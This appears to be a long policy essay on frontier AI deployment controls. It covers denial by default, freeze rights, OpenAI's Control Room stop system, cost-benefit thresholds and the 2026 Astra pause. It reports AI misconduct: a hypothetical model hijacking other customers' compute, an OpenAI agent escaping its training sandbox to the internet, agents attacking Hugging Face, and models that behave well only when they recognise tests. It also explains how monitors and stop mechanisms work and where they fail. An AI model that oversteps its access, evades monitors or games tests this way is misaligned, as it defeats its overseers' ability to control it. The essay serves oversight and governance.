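The argument could fail in three places. The first step relies on experts' accounts of how attacks work, and outsiders cannot check the details because Anthropic kept them secret to avoid helping attackers. The third step is open to doubt because red-teamers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks before launch, though Anthropic says it found effective fixes for them. The classifiers also covered only biological weapons at first, although the threshold included three other kinds.

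The argument fails if someone steals the weights, so Anthropic needed a second argument about security. It described more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its servers. Because a model's weights are so large, these limits would slow a thief enough that the company could notice the theft. In the same month, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the feared attacks involve many people with unguarded access, which a jailbreak is more likely to give them than a theft. This is plausible, but it also shows that a developer can meet its burden more easily by reducing what it has to prove.

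Arguments that a model can be trusted are harder to support. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by acting on goals that nobody intended. It argues that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely, and that existing safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

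Anthropic gives four kinds of evidence that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely": experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It judges that each alone makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to reach a stronger conclusion is reasonable only if they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could undermine several at once, and Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment.

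### Who judges the argument

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the argument is good enough. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information. The Trust can also request one.

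The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation's success should not depend entirely on working with AI companies. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. By then the chief executive and the officer have already made their decision, although Anthropic wants to move the review earlier. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written when the company introduced this system, welcomes the greater transparency but notes that it still relies largely on self-reporting.

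OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leaders can decide without the group, but the board may reverse their decision, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They found that none of the twelve companies they studied commits to letting outside evaluators publish findings without interference.

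The question the judges must answer has changed too. Anthropic used to promise that its safeguards would keep risk below an acceptable level. Now it must explain in its reports whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, which means weighing the downsides of waiting against the harm that waiting might prevent.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose delaying a release by 30 days costs $300 million, and the developer would use the delay to build safeguards that cut the probability of the model causing $100 billion of harm from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Releasing now has an expected loss of $1 billion. Waiting has an expected loss of $100 million plus the $300 million cost of the delay, so it saves an expected $600 million.

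In general, if *p* is the probability of harm without the delay, *q* the probability after it, *C* the cost of waiting and *H* the size of the harm, waiting pays when:

*p* > *q* + *C*/*H*

With these figures, the break-even point is 0.1 percent + 0.3 percent = 0.4 percent. It moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Waiting pays if the starting probability exceeds |
|---|---|
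| Original figures | 0.4% |
| The harm is $1 trillion | 0.13% |
| Waiting costs $1 billion, including benefits lost to users | 1.1% |
| The company counts only the $10 billion it would lose itself | 3.1% |
| The delay only halves the probability | 0.6% |

A company that counts only its own losses would release a model with a 2 percent chance of causing the harm, even though society as a whole would lose heavily on that decision. This is a strong reason not to leave the judgment entirely to the company. The developer must also use the time well, since a delay that produces no better safeguards costs $300 million and prevents nothing (last row).

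In practice, nobody knows the starting probability. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it is 0.1 percent, and a 10 percent chance that it is 5 percent because the model is much more dangerous than it looks. The average is 0.59 percent (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5), so waiting is the better choice, even though it will probably prove unnecessary. If the developer relied on the most likely value instead, it would release the model.

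However, this answer depends heavily on the probability the developer gives the bad case. If it is 5 percent instead of 10, the average falls to about 0.35 percent and releasing becomes the better choice. The decision changes at about 6 percent, and no test can establish whether 5 or 10 percent is the right estimate. A company under commercial pressure could easily settle on the lower figure. This supports fixing a rule in advance, as denial by default does, even though the rule will sometimes cause unnecessary delays.

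Whether the developer can reverse its decision matters as much as the probabilities. Suppose that 30 more days of testing would show whether the bad case is true, and that the 5 percent risk is spread evenly over a year. A developer that hosts the model could release it now, keep testing, and withdraw it after 30 days if the bad case is confirmed. The expected loss from that month is about $41 million (10 percent × 5 percent × 30/365 × $100 billion), much less than the cost of waiting. A developer that published the weights could not withdraw them. The avoidable loss would then be about $490 million (10 percent × 4.9 percentage points × $100 billion), which is more than the cost of waiting.

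The comparison may understate the risks of early hosted releases. An attacker could obtain instructions in the first month and use them later, and a company may hesitate to withdraw a product that customers rely on.

The arithmetic also puts deaths and money on the same scale. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk limits draw most strongly on the ethical principle of utility, and that regulators sometimes use other criteria, such as whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable or whether the people exposed have consented. Under the first criterion, a developer might have to add a cheap safeguard even if its model was already below the break-even point.

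### What company policies promise

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave lower scores to phrases like "we may consider" than to firm commitments. Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others checked the scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

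To earn full marks on the criterion for halting, a company must commit to pausing development or deployment if it cannot show that its safeguards are adequate. It must also explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a model already in use. No company scored above 50 percent.

| Company | Score on halting | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | Would pause training of more capable models, but its wording on deployment is weaker |
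| OpenAI | 50% | Would halt development at the Critical level, but does not cover withdrawing a model |
| Meta | 50% | Would stop development, but only if its model "uniquely" enables the feared scenario |
| xAI | 50% | "May" temporarily shut a system down |
| Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Nvidia | 25% | No clear, binding commitment |
| Google DeepMind, Naver | 10% | No clear, binding commitment |
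| Cohere | 0% | No commitment |

METR's survey seems more encouraging because it counted whether policies had any conditions for halting deployment, and nine of twelve did. Stelling and colleagues graded how firm those conditions were. Companies did much better at describing how they make release decisions, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 percent. Most had therefore written down a procedure for deciding on a release without committing to refuse one.

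The study grades published text, so a careful company with a vague policy may score below a careless one with a detailed policy. Scoring involves judgment, and SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The halting criterion counts for only about 3 percent of the overall score, so a company's overall rank is weak evidence of whether it would stop. The researchers graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, before the company dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

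A company may also withhold models when its policy does not require it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In version 3.4 of its policy, which was then in force, Anthropic promises such pauses in some cases and says it would "strongly consider" them in others. A voluntary pause can protect the public as effectively as a mandatory one while it lasts, but the company can end it at any time.

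The promises also depend on what a company means by "deployment". If the word covers only public release, a company can use a dangerous model internally for months without meeting its deployment standards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy explicitly applied those standards to use by employees as well as customers. The requirements for internal use were less strict, with access controls and monitoring in place of the intensive red-teaming needed for a general release.

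Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to report on an internal model if it could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. At a minimum, this covers any model doing large-scale research with full autonomy. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that such a model is in use, so the public may learn of the risk only after the model is in use. Anthropic has a separate review process before internal deployment. OpenAI's misuse safeguards at its High level apply only to releases outside the company.

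### Objections to denial by default

Denial by default can set a standard lower than proof of safety. Requiring proof would amount to a permanent ban, because testers cannot try every prompt and a new tool may give the model an ability it lacked during testing. Anthropic only had to find it unlikely that a model had reached a threshold, and the company now recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety.

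This answers the objection in principle, but people will still disagree about which arguments are strong. The evidence may also become less reliable as models improve. Anthropic anticipates in its policy that AI systems could do much of the research behind a risk assessment and also be able to manipulate its results. It therefore calls for very high standards of evidence at that point, when developers will find them hardest to meet.

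A delay can also harm the people the rule is meant to protect. A model that finds software flaws can help companies repair them, and attackers will keep using other tools while defenders wait. If a 30-day delay allowed an extra $700 million of damage from cyberattacks, the total cost of the delay would be $1 billion, and the break-even probability in the example would rise from 0.4 to 1.1 percent.

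How much this matters depends on the field. Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities" for weapons that a novice could build with a model's help. The case for withholding a model is therefore stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, where a developer can also limit the downside of withholding by giving defenders access first.

Evaluators could also become a bottleneck. An outside group with two teams that each need six weeks to assess a model could handle about 17 models a year. If twelve companies each submitted two models a year, seven models would still be waiting at the end of the first year, and the queue would keep growing. Anthropic has had this problem with its own staff. It originally required a full assessment every three months, then extended the interval to six because its teams were putting frequent tests ahead of thorough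 ones. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for outside reviews of whole risk reports.

Regulators and companies could shorten the queue by using quick tests to clear weak models and by accepting one safety case for a group of similar models, as Anthropic suggests. They could also train more evaluators. A developer that loses $10 million for every day it waits has good reason to pay for them, but evaluators who depend on its money may be less candid. The shortage is a good reason to build evaluation capacity before a strict rule takes effect, but a weaker reason to reject the rule, because releasing untested models only moves the risk from the developer to the public.

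### Limited access for vetted users

A developer can deny a model to the public and still let some people use it. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale with Opus 4. Its classifiers would sometimes block biologists' legitimate questions, so organisations could apply for exemptions from some of the classifiers. Anthropic required an established relationship with the organisation, and checked its legitimacy, its basic security and whether it had followed the usage rules. Anthropic still monitored exempt users and could switch the classifiers back on.

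*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* extends the idea to the whole industry. It proposes open access to weak models for learning, registration for more capable research models, and access to frontier models only for vetted organisations with a legitimate need. The most worrying of four factors would determine a system's tier: its abilities, how independently it acts, the field it works in and its intended use. Until its developer demonstrates that it is safe, a model would get the narrowest access its tier allows or move to a stricter tier. Independent bodies would set the tiers, so that developers do not classify their own models.

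In the cost example, suppose that serving vetted users during the 30 days recovers $100 million of the $300 million the developer would otherwise lose. Limited access is then better than complete denial if those users add less than 0.1 percentage points to the probability of the $100 billion harm ($100 million ÷ $100 billion). The developer also learns how people use the model, which may help it make the case for a wider release.

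Vetting can exclude legitimate users. Anthropic's requirement of an established relationship favours existing customers, but a small hospital or a volunteer software project with no history with the company may badly need a defensive tool. Attackers may also steal a vetted user's account. Vetting works well against a danger that comes from large numbers of unskilled people, because few of them could pass the checks. It protects less against a well-funded team with real scientists, which might set up a convincing laboratory and apply, so the developer would still need to monitor the people it had approved.

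## Freezing a class of deployment and lifting the freeze

A new test result, a widely shared jailbreak or an incident can invalidate the safety case for a model already in use. Someone then has to halt the affected uses while the developer finds out what went wrong.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave an early and detailed plan for doing this with models that a developer hosts. They adapted the methods that cybersecurity teams use to handle incidents, and described five kinds of correction:

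- **Users:** block some people, or admit only those on an approved list.
- **Frequency:** cap the number of prompts, users or actions in a given time.
- **Features:** filter the model's answers, shorten its working memory or limit how independently it acts.
- **Uses:** prohibit high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from tools such as a web browser.
- **Shutdown:** withdraw the model from the market, cut the power, destroy it, or keep it offline until an independent review approves its return.

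A correction milder than a freeze is sometimes enough. In one scenario, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, which lets customers run agents without interruption. Opposition forces then use such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers and keeps the model running. A freeze is for cases where no milder measure will reliably work or nobody yet knows the cause.

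### The terms of a freeze right

A company could write a standing freeze right along these lines. The periods are illustrative, except for the 30 minutes, which OpenAI uses.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Holder | The security lead on duty, with named deputies at all hours, any of whom can act alone |
| Evidence | A tripwire result, an incident, a broken safeguard, or a serious alert that staff cannot clear within 30 minutes |
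| Scope | Every deployment class that relies on the safeguard or assumption in doubt |
| First period | 72 hours |
| Review | A panel with no responsibility for sales ends the freeze or extends it, by up to 30 days at a time |
| If the panel does not decide | The freeze continues and the question goes to the board |
| Ending | The panel finds that the alarm was false, or accepts a new safety case for the class |

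One person can start this freeze, but only the panel can lift it. That makes sense when an unnecessary freeze would interrupt service for some hours, while failing to freeze could allow irreversible harm. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's andon cord, which any production-line worker can pull to stop the line. Amazon similarly lets its customer service agents withdraw a product that customers report as defective. An AI company might let any employee pause a single job but allow only the security lead to freeze a whole class of deployment.

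The scope of a freeze depends on its cause. If a jailbreak defeats the filters on the paid interface, and the public product uses the same filters, both should close. Internal research that doesn't rely on those filters can continue. When nobody knows the cause, the holder has to freeze widely and let the panel reopen classes as evidence shows that it is safe to do so.

### Why the authority must come before the emergency

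At OpenAI, an advisory group usually makes recommendations and leaders then decide. This suits a release that staff have planned for weeks, but it would be slow in the middle of the night.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical overnight incident in which a user asks a model to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, the model hijacks other customers' requests and replaces them with pieces of its own problem. Customers start marking answers as unsatisfactory, and when the share of answers marked this way passes 3 percent, an automatic limit closes the interface to all but a short list of essential users. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that someone or something has hacked the system, but the chief executive and the head of information security are asleep. The team's lead shuts the model down without further approval, as the response plan allows.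 Without that plan, the lead would have had to wait for someone more senior or act without authority.

Contracts are another reason to decide early. A customer's contract may guarantee a minimum amount of service, which puts pressure on the developer to bring back a dangerous model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend clauses that explicitly permit corrections, emergency exceptions to the guarantees, and refunds agreed in advance.

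The pressure not to freeze a model grows as more people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that are built into many other products. A developer that freezes its model may also lose customers to a less careful competitor. The person with the authority to freeze the model should not have to weigh that risk during an incident.

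There may be little time to consult anyone. OpenAI made its August announcement about Astra one day after concluding that the model might be Critical.

### Thirty minutes and 35 seconds

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

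This is a small-scale form of denial by default, because staff who want the job to continue have to clear it. "Expected to pause" leaves some room for discretion, although Fortune (2026) says the procedure calls for an immediate pause. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

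In November 2026 OpenAI announced a faster way to carry out the decision. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works:

1. Every research job has an identification number.
2. When a monitor or a person decides to stop a job, Control Room receives its number.
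3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If it does not, the software refuses the request and the model produces nothing more.

The software caches recent permissions, so a job can keep running on an old permission for up to 35 seconds after it should have stopped. OpenAI is trying to remove that delay.

The speed of a freeze matters because a company may run many copies of a model at once. If 50,000 sessions share a fault and each takes 10 actions a minute, such as sending a message or running a command, each minute of delay allows 500,000 more actions.

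| Time until the sessions stop | Actions taken |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | about 290,000 |
| 30 minutes | 15 million |
| 2.5 hours | 75 million |

Most of these actions might be harmless, but a fault that causes damage once in a million actions would do so about 15 times in half an hour.

The 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to stop the job. If the alert takes 30 minutes and the decision another 30, the 50,000 sessions take about 30.3 million actions before they stop, only 1 percent of them in the last 35 seconds. Halving the decision time would prevent 7.5 million actions, compared with 290,000 from making the stop instantaneous.

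A quick alert does little good, however, if the stop doesn't work. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent reached the public internet from a training sandbox. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. That was two hours longer than the August rule allowed for an unresolved alarm.

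### When software should freeze first and ask later

A company can save the decision time by letting software impose the freeze. Suppose that waiting 30 minutes for a human decision costs *D* if the alert is real, and that an unnecessary freeze costs *F*. Freezing at once is the better choice if the probability that the alert is real exceeds:

*F* ÷ (*F* + *D*)

If *D* is $5 million and unnecessarily stopping a research job costs $10,000 in idle chips, software should stop the job when the chance that the alert is real exceeds 0.2 percent. If unnecessarily closing a public product costs $2 million, the threshold for closing it rises to about 29 percent. A company can therefore stop research jobs on slight suspicion, but needs stronger evidence or a milder automatic response for products that many people use.

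O'Brien and colleagues recommend both automatic and manual triggers. Automatic triggers suit failures that the company can define clearly in advance and that happen too fast for people to intervene. People have to trigger the response to dangers that nobody thought to define. If alerts are wrong too often, staff start to dismiss them all, so the paper recommends a low threshold for mild responses such as filtering and a high one for shutdown.

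Monitoring can also miss the problem. OpenAI's system reads a model's written reasoning along with its actions, but Fortune notes research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. Pachocki told the magazine that OpenAI had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions. The holder of a freeze right should still be able to act on other evidence, such as network records or a complaint from outside the company.

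### Training, research and internal agents

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* groups the company's safeguards into three categories: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A freeze needs finer categories, because a developer's control over a model depends on how it makes the model available.

The developer has the most control during training and internal research. A system like Control Room can stop reinforcement learning, which depends on the model's own attempts at tasks. In pretraining, the model learns by predicting existing text instead, so the developer needs another way to halt it. Researchers can fall back on an older model or continue later from a saved copy, but they lose time and chips sit idle.

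A freeze can be limited to jobs that share a dangerous feature. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access.

Stopping a model's output does not undo what the model has already done. If an agent has started a program on another machine, the program may keep running after the model stops. Someone has to find and stop it separately.

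The same is true of internal agents, which write code and carry out tasks for employees. For one such agent, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews each whole session, pauses it if the agent seems to be evading a restriction, and alerts the user. The user can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. The user's approval may be enough to resume a single doubtful session, because the user knows the task. It is not enough to lift a class-wide freeze, because the user wants the work finished and can't see whether thousands of other sessions have the same fault.

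If the company freezes all its internal agents, employees must do the work themselves or use an older model. A company that relies on agents to maintain its systems may then take longer to repair the fault that caused the freeze. It should keep enough people who can run those systems and repair such a fault without the frozen model.

### Partners, paying customers and the public

Vetted partners are easier to cut off than the public because they are few and known to the developer. For its specialised model GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI requires a list of approved projects and network addresses, and removing an entry ends that partner's access. The partner still has whatever the model produced before then, which may include details of unpatched software flaws.

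A developer may want to exempt its partners from a freeze, since some of them protect hospitals or power plants. O'Brien and colleagues describe a case in which this would be a mistake. Attackers use a model leaked from another company to find ways around the safeguards on a developer's hosted model. The developer considers keeping access open for approved customers but decides that the attackers could break into their accounts, so it closes the model to everyone. The most critical customers fall back on weaker systems or human operators.

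On a paid interface, the developer can refuse every request from every customer. Stopping one suspicious conversation is harder and depends on how the customer's software connects. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* distinguishes three arrangements:

| Connection | What the monitor can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer Responses interface, with features that link successive requests | Recognise a continued conversation and block it |
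| The same interface without those features | Send an alert, but not stop the conversation automatically |
| The Chat Completions interface | Nothing, though other safety checks apply |

When OpenAI blocks a request before the answer begins, the customer's software receives a specific error code. The customer has to program the software to recognise the code and stop safely. A badly designed program might keep retrying, or pass the half-finished task to another company's model that has no record of the earlier steps. The model's developer cannot prevent customers from switching to a competitor, and may not know who uses the products its customers have built.

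Freezing a public product affects the most people and may have to be broader than the danger requires. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer that wants to freeze access for only some users must have a way to identify them in place before an emergency.

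The 35-second figure applies only to OpenAI's research, which runs through a different system from its public services. The company says the public services use a more centralised design and that it can already take models offline in an emergency, 凤凰网 reports.

### Other firms' clouds and released weights

Developers also let cloud companies run their models. Stan relays a warning that large models run in data centres around the world, and that a developer may not control all of those centres. They are set up so that no single failure, such as a power cut, stops the service, which also makes it harder to switch off. A developer can stop a model on its own machines, but it can only ask a cloud company to do so, under whatever contract they have. Customers can switch to an older model on the same cloud if the provider still offers one.

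Contracts with cloud companies should require them to obey a freeze within a stated time, report every copy of the model and take part in drills. O'Brien and colleagues note that a cloud company can also shut a model down itself, which is useful if the developer's controls fail. In an extreme case, the company can cut the power to the machines.

Once a model's weights are released, the developer can only take down the official copy, publish a warning and hold back the next version. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude open models from their plan and call the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for such models. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right points.

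A freeze on model weights is effective only before they are released. A developer could host a model for several months first and publish the weights only if no serious problem appears. This would miss dangers that arise only after people retrain the model, and it would delay outside researchers' access to the weights. But during those months, the developer could still reverse a mistake.

### What a company has to build

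Whoever has the authority to freeze deployment needs an inventory of running copies. O'Brien and colleagues recommend recording who has access to the model and how, whether anyone else holds the full weights, and where each copy runs.

Missing a few copies can matter more than stopping all of them slowly. Suppose the freeze in the earlier example reaches 99.9 percent of the 50,000 sessions. The remaining 50 together continue to take 500 actions a minute, so in less than ten hours they take more actions than all 50,000 sessions did in 35 seconds.

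Access must also be easy to revoke. It helps if permission expires quickly and each copy has to renew it, because a copy that loses contact with the control system then stops on its own. Control Room works similarly. 凤凰网 reports that if Control Room fails, or someone shuts it down or tampers with it, OpenAI's software refuses all the research requests that depend on it until the service returns. So a model can't escape a freeze by disabling the control system.

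Refusing by default means that work stops whenever the control system is unavailable. If that were 0.1 percent of the time, all the work that depends on the system would stop for about nine hours a year. A research department can tolerate that, but a hospital that uses the model to monitor patients would need a backup.

The replacement is often an older or weaker model. OpenAI's coding tool Codex sometimes holds a request for extra safety checks and may offer to retry it on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. It tells the user about any switch, which matters because a weaker model may fail at a task the user assumes it can do.

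An older model may have the same fault. In the scenario about the antiviral drug, the company refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked whether that model would also hijack requests. O'Brien and colleagues add that in some areas, such as launching nuclear weapons, relying on a fallback may be riskier than never involving AI in the decision.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause damage. For example, an agent moving a hospital's records to a new database might leave half of them in the old one. Letting it finish would be simple, but would give it more time to do harm if the agent itself is the suspected problem. Ordinary software around the agent should record each step so that people can complete or reverse the work without the model. When the agent is stopped, that software should also lock the records and cancel the agent's passwords.

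Staff then have to practise, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend training them for the most likely and most damaging incidents, and for strange behaviour that nobody has predicted. A useful drill measures the time from the first alert until the last copy takes its last action, and includes the cloud companies and some customers. Companies need to run drills often, because a few successes are weak evidence that the stop works. If it works in 20 drills out of 20, it could still fail about one time in seven, by the same calculation testers use for a run of failed attempts.

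### How markets and medicine end a freeze

Stock exchanges and drug regulators have long used temporary halts. US exchanges stop all trading in shares after a steep fall in the S&P 500 index, a mechanism called a circuit breaker. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can place a clinical hold on a drug trial.

| | Circuit breaker | Clinical hold |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The index falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous day's close | Participants face an unreasonable and significant risk, or the FDA lacks the information to judge the risk |
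| Duration | 15 minutes for a fall of 7 or 13 percent before 3:25 p.m.; the rest of the day for 20 percent | No fixed limit |
| Exit | Trading reopens automatically | The FDA answers within 30 days of a complete response, and the trial resumes only with its permission |

A stock market circuit breaker can end automatically because the pause itself is the remedy, giving traders time to check their information and find buyers. A model does not become safer while it is switched off, so an automatic end suits only the short pause in which staff check whether an alarm is real. The circuit breaker's preset trigger is a better example for AI companies to follow, since nobody has to argue during a crash about whether a 7 percent fall is serious enough.

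A clinical hold is a closer precedent for freezing a dangerous model. The FDA can impose one because it lacks information, much as a developer under denial by default must act when it cannot rule out a dangerous ability. Participants already taking the drug normally have to stop, but the FDA can let them continue if stopping would endanger them. A developer can likewise let safety-critical customers keep using the model if cutting them off would endanger people.

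Medicine also has a procedure for pausing before anyone knows the cause of a problem. During the COVID-19 pandemic, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused trials after participants fell ill, although the products might not have been responsible. O'Brien and colleagues describe how the procedure works. The researcher in charge reports the illness to the company, which informs the FDA and an independent safety board. Either the company or the board can pause the trial. The board then investigates and recommends whether to restart, and the regulators accept the recommendation or ask for more information.

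That procedure separates the people who stop the trial from those who approve restarting it, but it can be slow. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and the United Kingdom to continue one of its trials. Lifting a freeze on a model with users in many countries could be similarly slow if several governments had the power to halt it.

### What has to change before a class reopens

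The conditions for lifting a freeze depend on why it began. After a false alarm, that class of deployment can resume once staff have found the cause of the alert. If a safeguard failed, the developer has to repair it and let people who did not build it try to break it again.

A freeze caused by a newly discovered ability is harder to end, because the model still has that ability. More tests might show that the first result was wrong. Otherwise, the developer needs a new safety case based on stronger safeguards or a narrower group of users.

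When the model itself has misbehaved, the developer may have to change or abandon it. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Before redeploying its internal agent, it trained the model to remember them better, added the monitor that pauses sessions, and gave users a clearer view of what the agent was doing. After the sandbox escape in September, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had validated its repairs and done more adversarial testing, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, and to start a new run with better alignment training. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 24 October that frontier training had restarted, about a month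 after the pause.

The tests for lifting the freeze should include some that the developer did not use while making the repair, because a model trained until it passes a test it had failed may have learned only to pass that test. O'Brien and colleagues want outside auditors and red teams to take part, and they call for an "extremely high bar" for any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. If no repair is good enough, the developer should retire the model.

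The developer can then lift the freeze in stages. After its August pause, OpenAI let research jobs resume one at a time as each met the new security requirements, and moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first. For a product, the developer can start with a small share of users. Suppose a fault affects one session in 1,000 and the repair has not worked. If the developer reopens all 50,000 sessions, it should expect about 50 failures. If it starts with 1,000 sessions, it should expect one, and has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one. It would need about 3,000 sessions without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, so it should not expand after only 1,000 sessions without one.

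Staged return works less well against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can wait until the whole class is open. A model that recognises the trial period might also behave well until it ends. The developer should therefore keep the extra monitoring in place for some time after the last stage.

### Expiry dates and the cost of waiting

An expiry date on a freeze can mean that the class reopens unless someone objects, or that the freeze continues but someone must decide again whether to keep it. The first rule contradicts denial by default, because a dangerous model would be released if the investigation ran past the expiry date. The second keeps people from forgetting about a freeze and doesn't reduce safety.

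OpenAI's extra checks on individual accounts are temporary, but new activity that looks risky extends them. This works when the danger comes from a user whose behaviour the company can watch. It would not work for a whole frozen class of deployment, because nobody is using the model, so a month without incidents is no evidence that lifting the freeze would be safe.

The arithmetic for deciding whether to delay a release can also apply to deciding when to lift a freeze. Suppose again that the possible harm is $100 billion and that waiting costs $10 million a day, or $70 million a week. Another week is worth its cost only if it lowers the probability of harm by more than 0.07 percentage points.

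| Length of freeze | Remaining probability of harm | Reduction in the last week | Value of that reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 1% | | |
| 1 week | 0.4% | 0.6 points | $600 million |
| 2 weeks | 0.2% | 0.2 points | $200 million |
| 3 weeks | 0.12% | 0.08 points | $80 million |
| 4 weeks | 0.1% | 0.02 points | $20 million |

In this example, the developer should reopen the class after three weeks, when the remaining risk has an expected cost of $120 million. If the model's future use is worth less than that to the developer and its users combined, the developer should retire the model instead. If the possible harm were $1 trillion, a fourth week of the freeze would be worth $200 million, so the freeze should last longer.

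Nobody will know these probabilities precisely, so it matters a lot who estimates them. A sales team will tend to conclude that the third week achieved nothing. The person who ordered the freeze may be slow to admit it was unnecessary. The panel should be independent of both and write down at the start what evidence would change its mind.

A freeze that is too hard to lift can also make the company less safe. If every freeze lasts for months, the security lead will hesitate to order one on a doubtful alert at night, when acting early would do the most good. A company that can clear a false alarm in a few hours can freeze more often. The opposite problem is a hold that nobody tries to end, so the FDA can classify a drug application as inactive after a year on hold. AI models go out of date faster than drugs, so a developer might have to present a new safety case within six months or retire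 the model.

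## Two freezes in 2026: OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which customers were already using, without citing any published threshold. In August, OpenAI halted some of the work on Astra, an unreleased model, because it might have crossed a threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework.

### Astra: four weeks from warning to release

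On the night of 6 August, after a few days of new test results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced this the next day and paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also told the US administration. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said it did so voluntarily.

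On 18 August, OpenAI reported that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many jobs involving Astra had yet to move to more secure systems. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

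It is hard to tell how much of this the threshold caused. In August, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of its agents' attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. On 1 September, it wrote that the two-week pause followed the attack and gave it time to secure its training systems. OpenAI probably would have paused some training after the attack even without a capability threshold. The measures that clearly came from the threshold are narrower: the halt to non-compliant work on Astra, the strictest security for the jobs that continued, and monitoring of Astra whenever it used tools.

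OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same announcement, judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. Two days later it began releasing the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promised access for paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days. The release began 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI had not announced a release date beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was delay.

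### The evidence for the Critical rating

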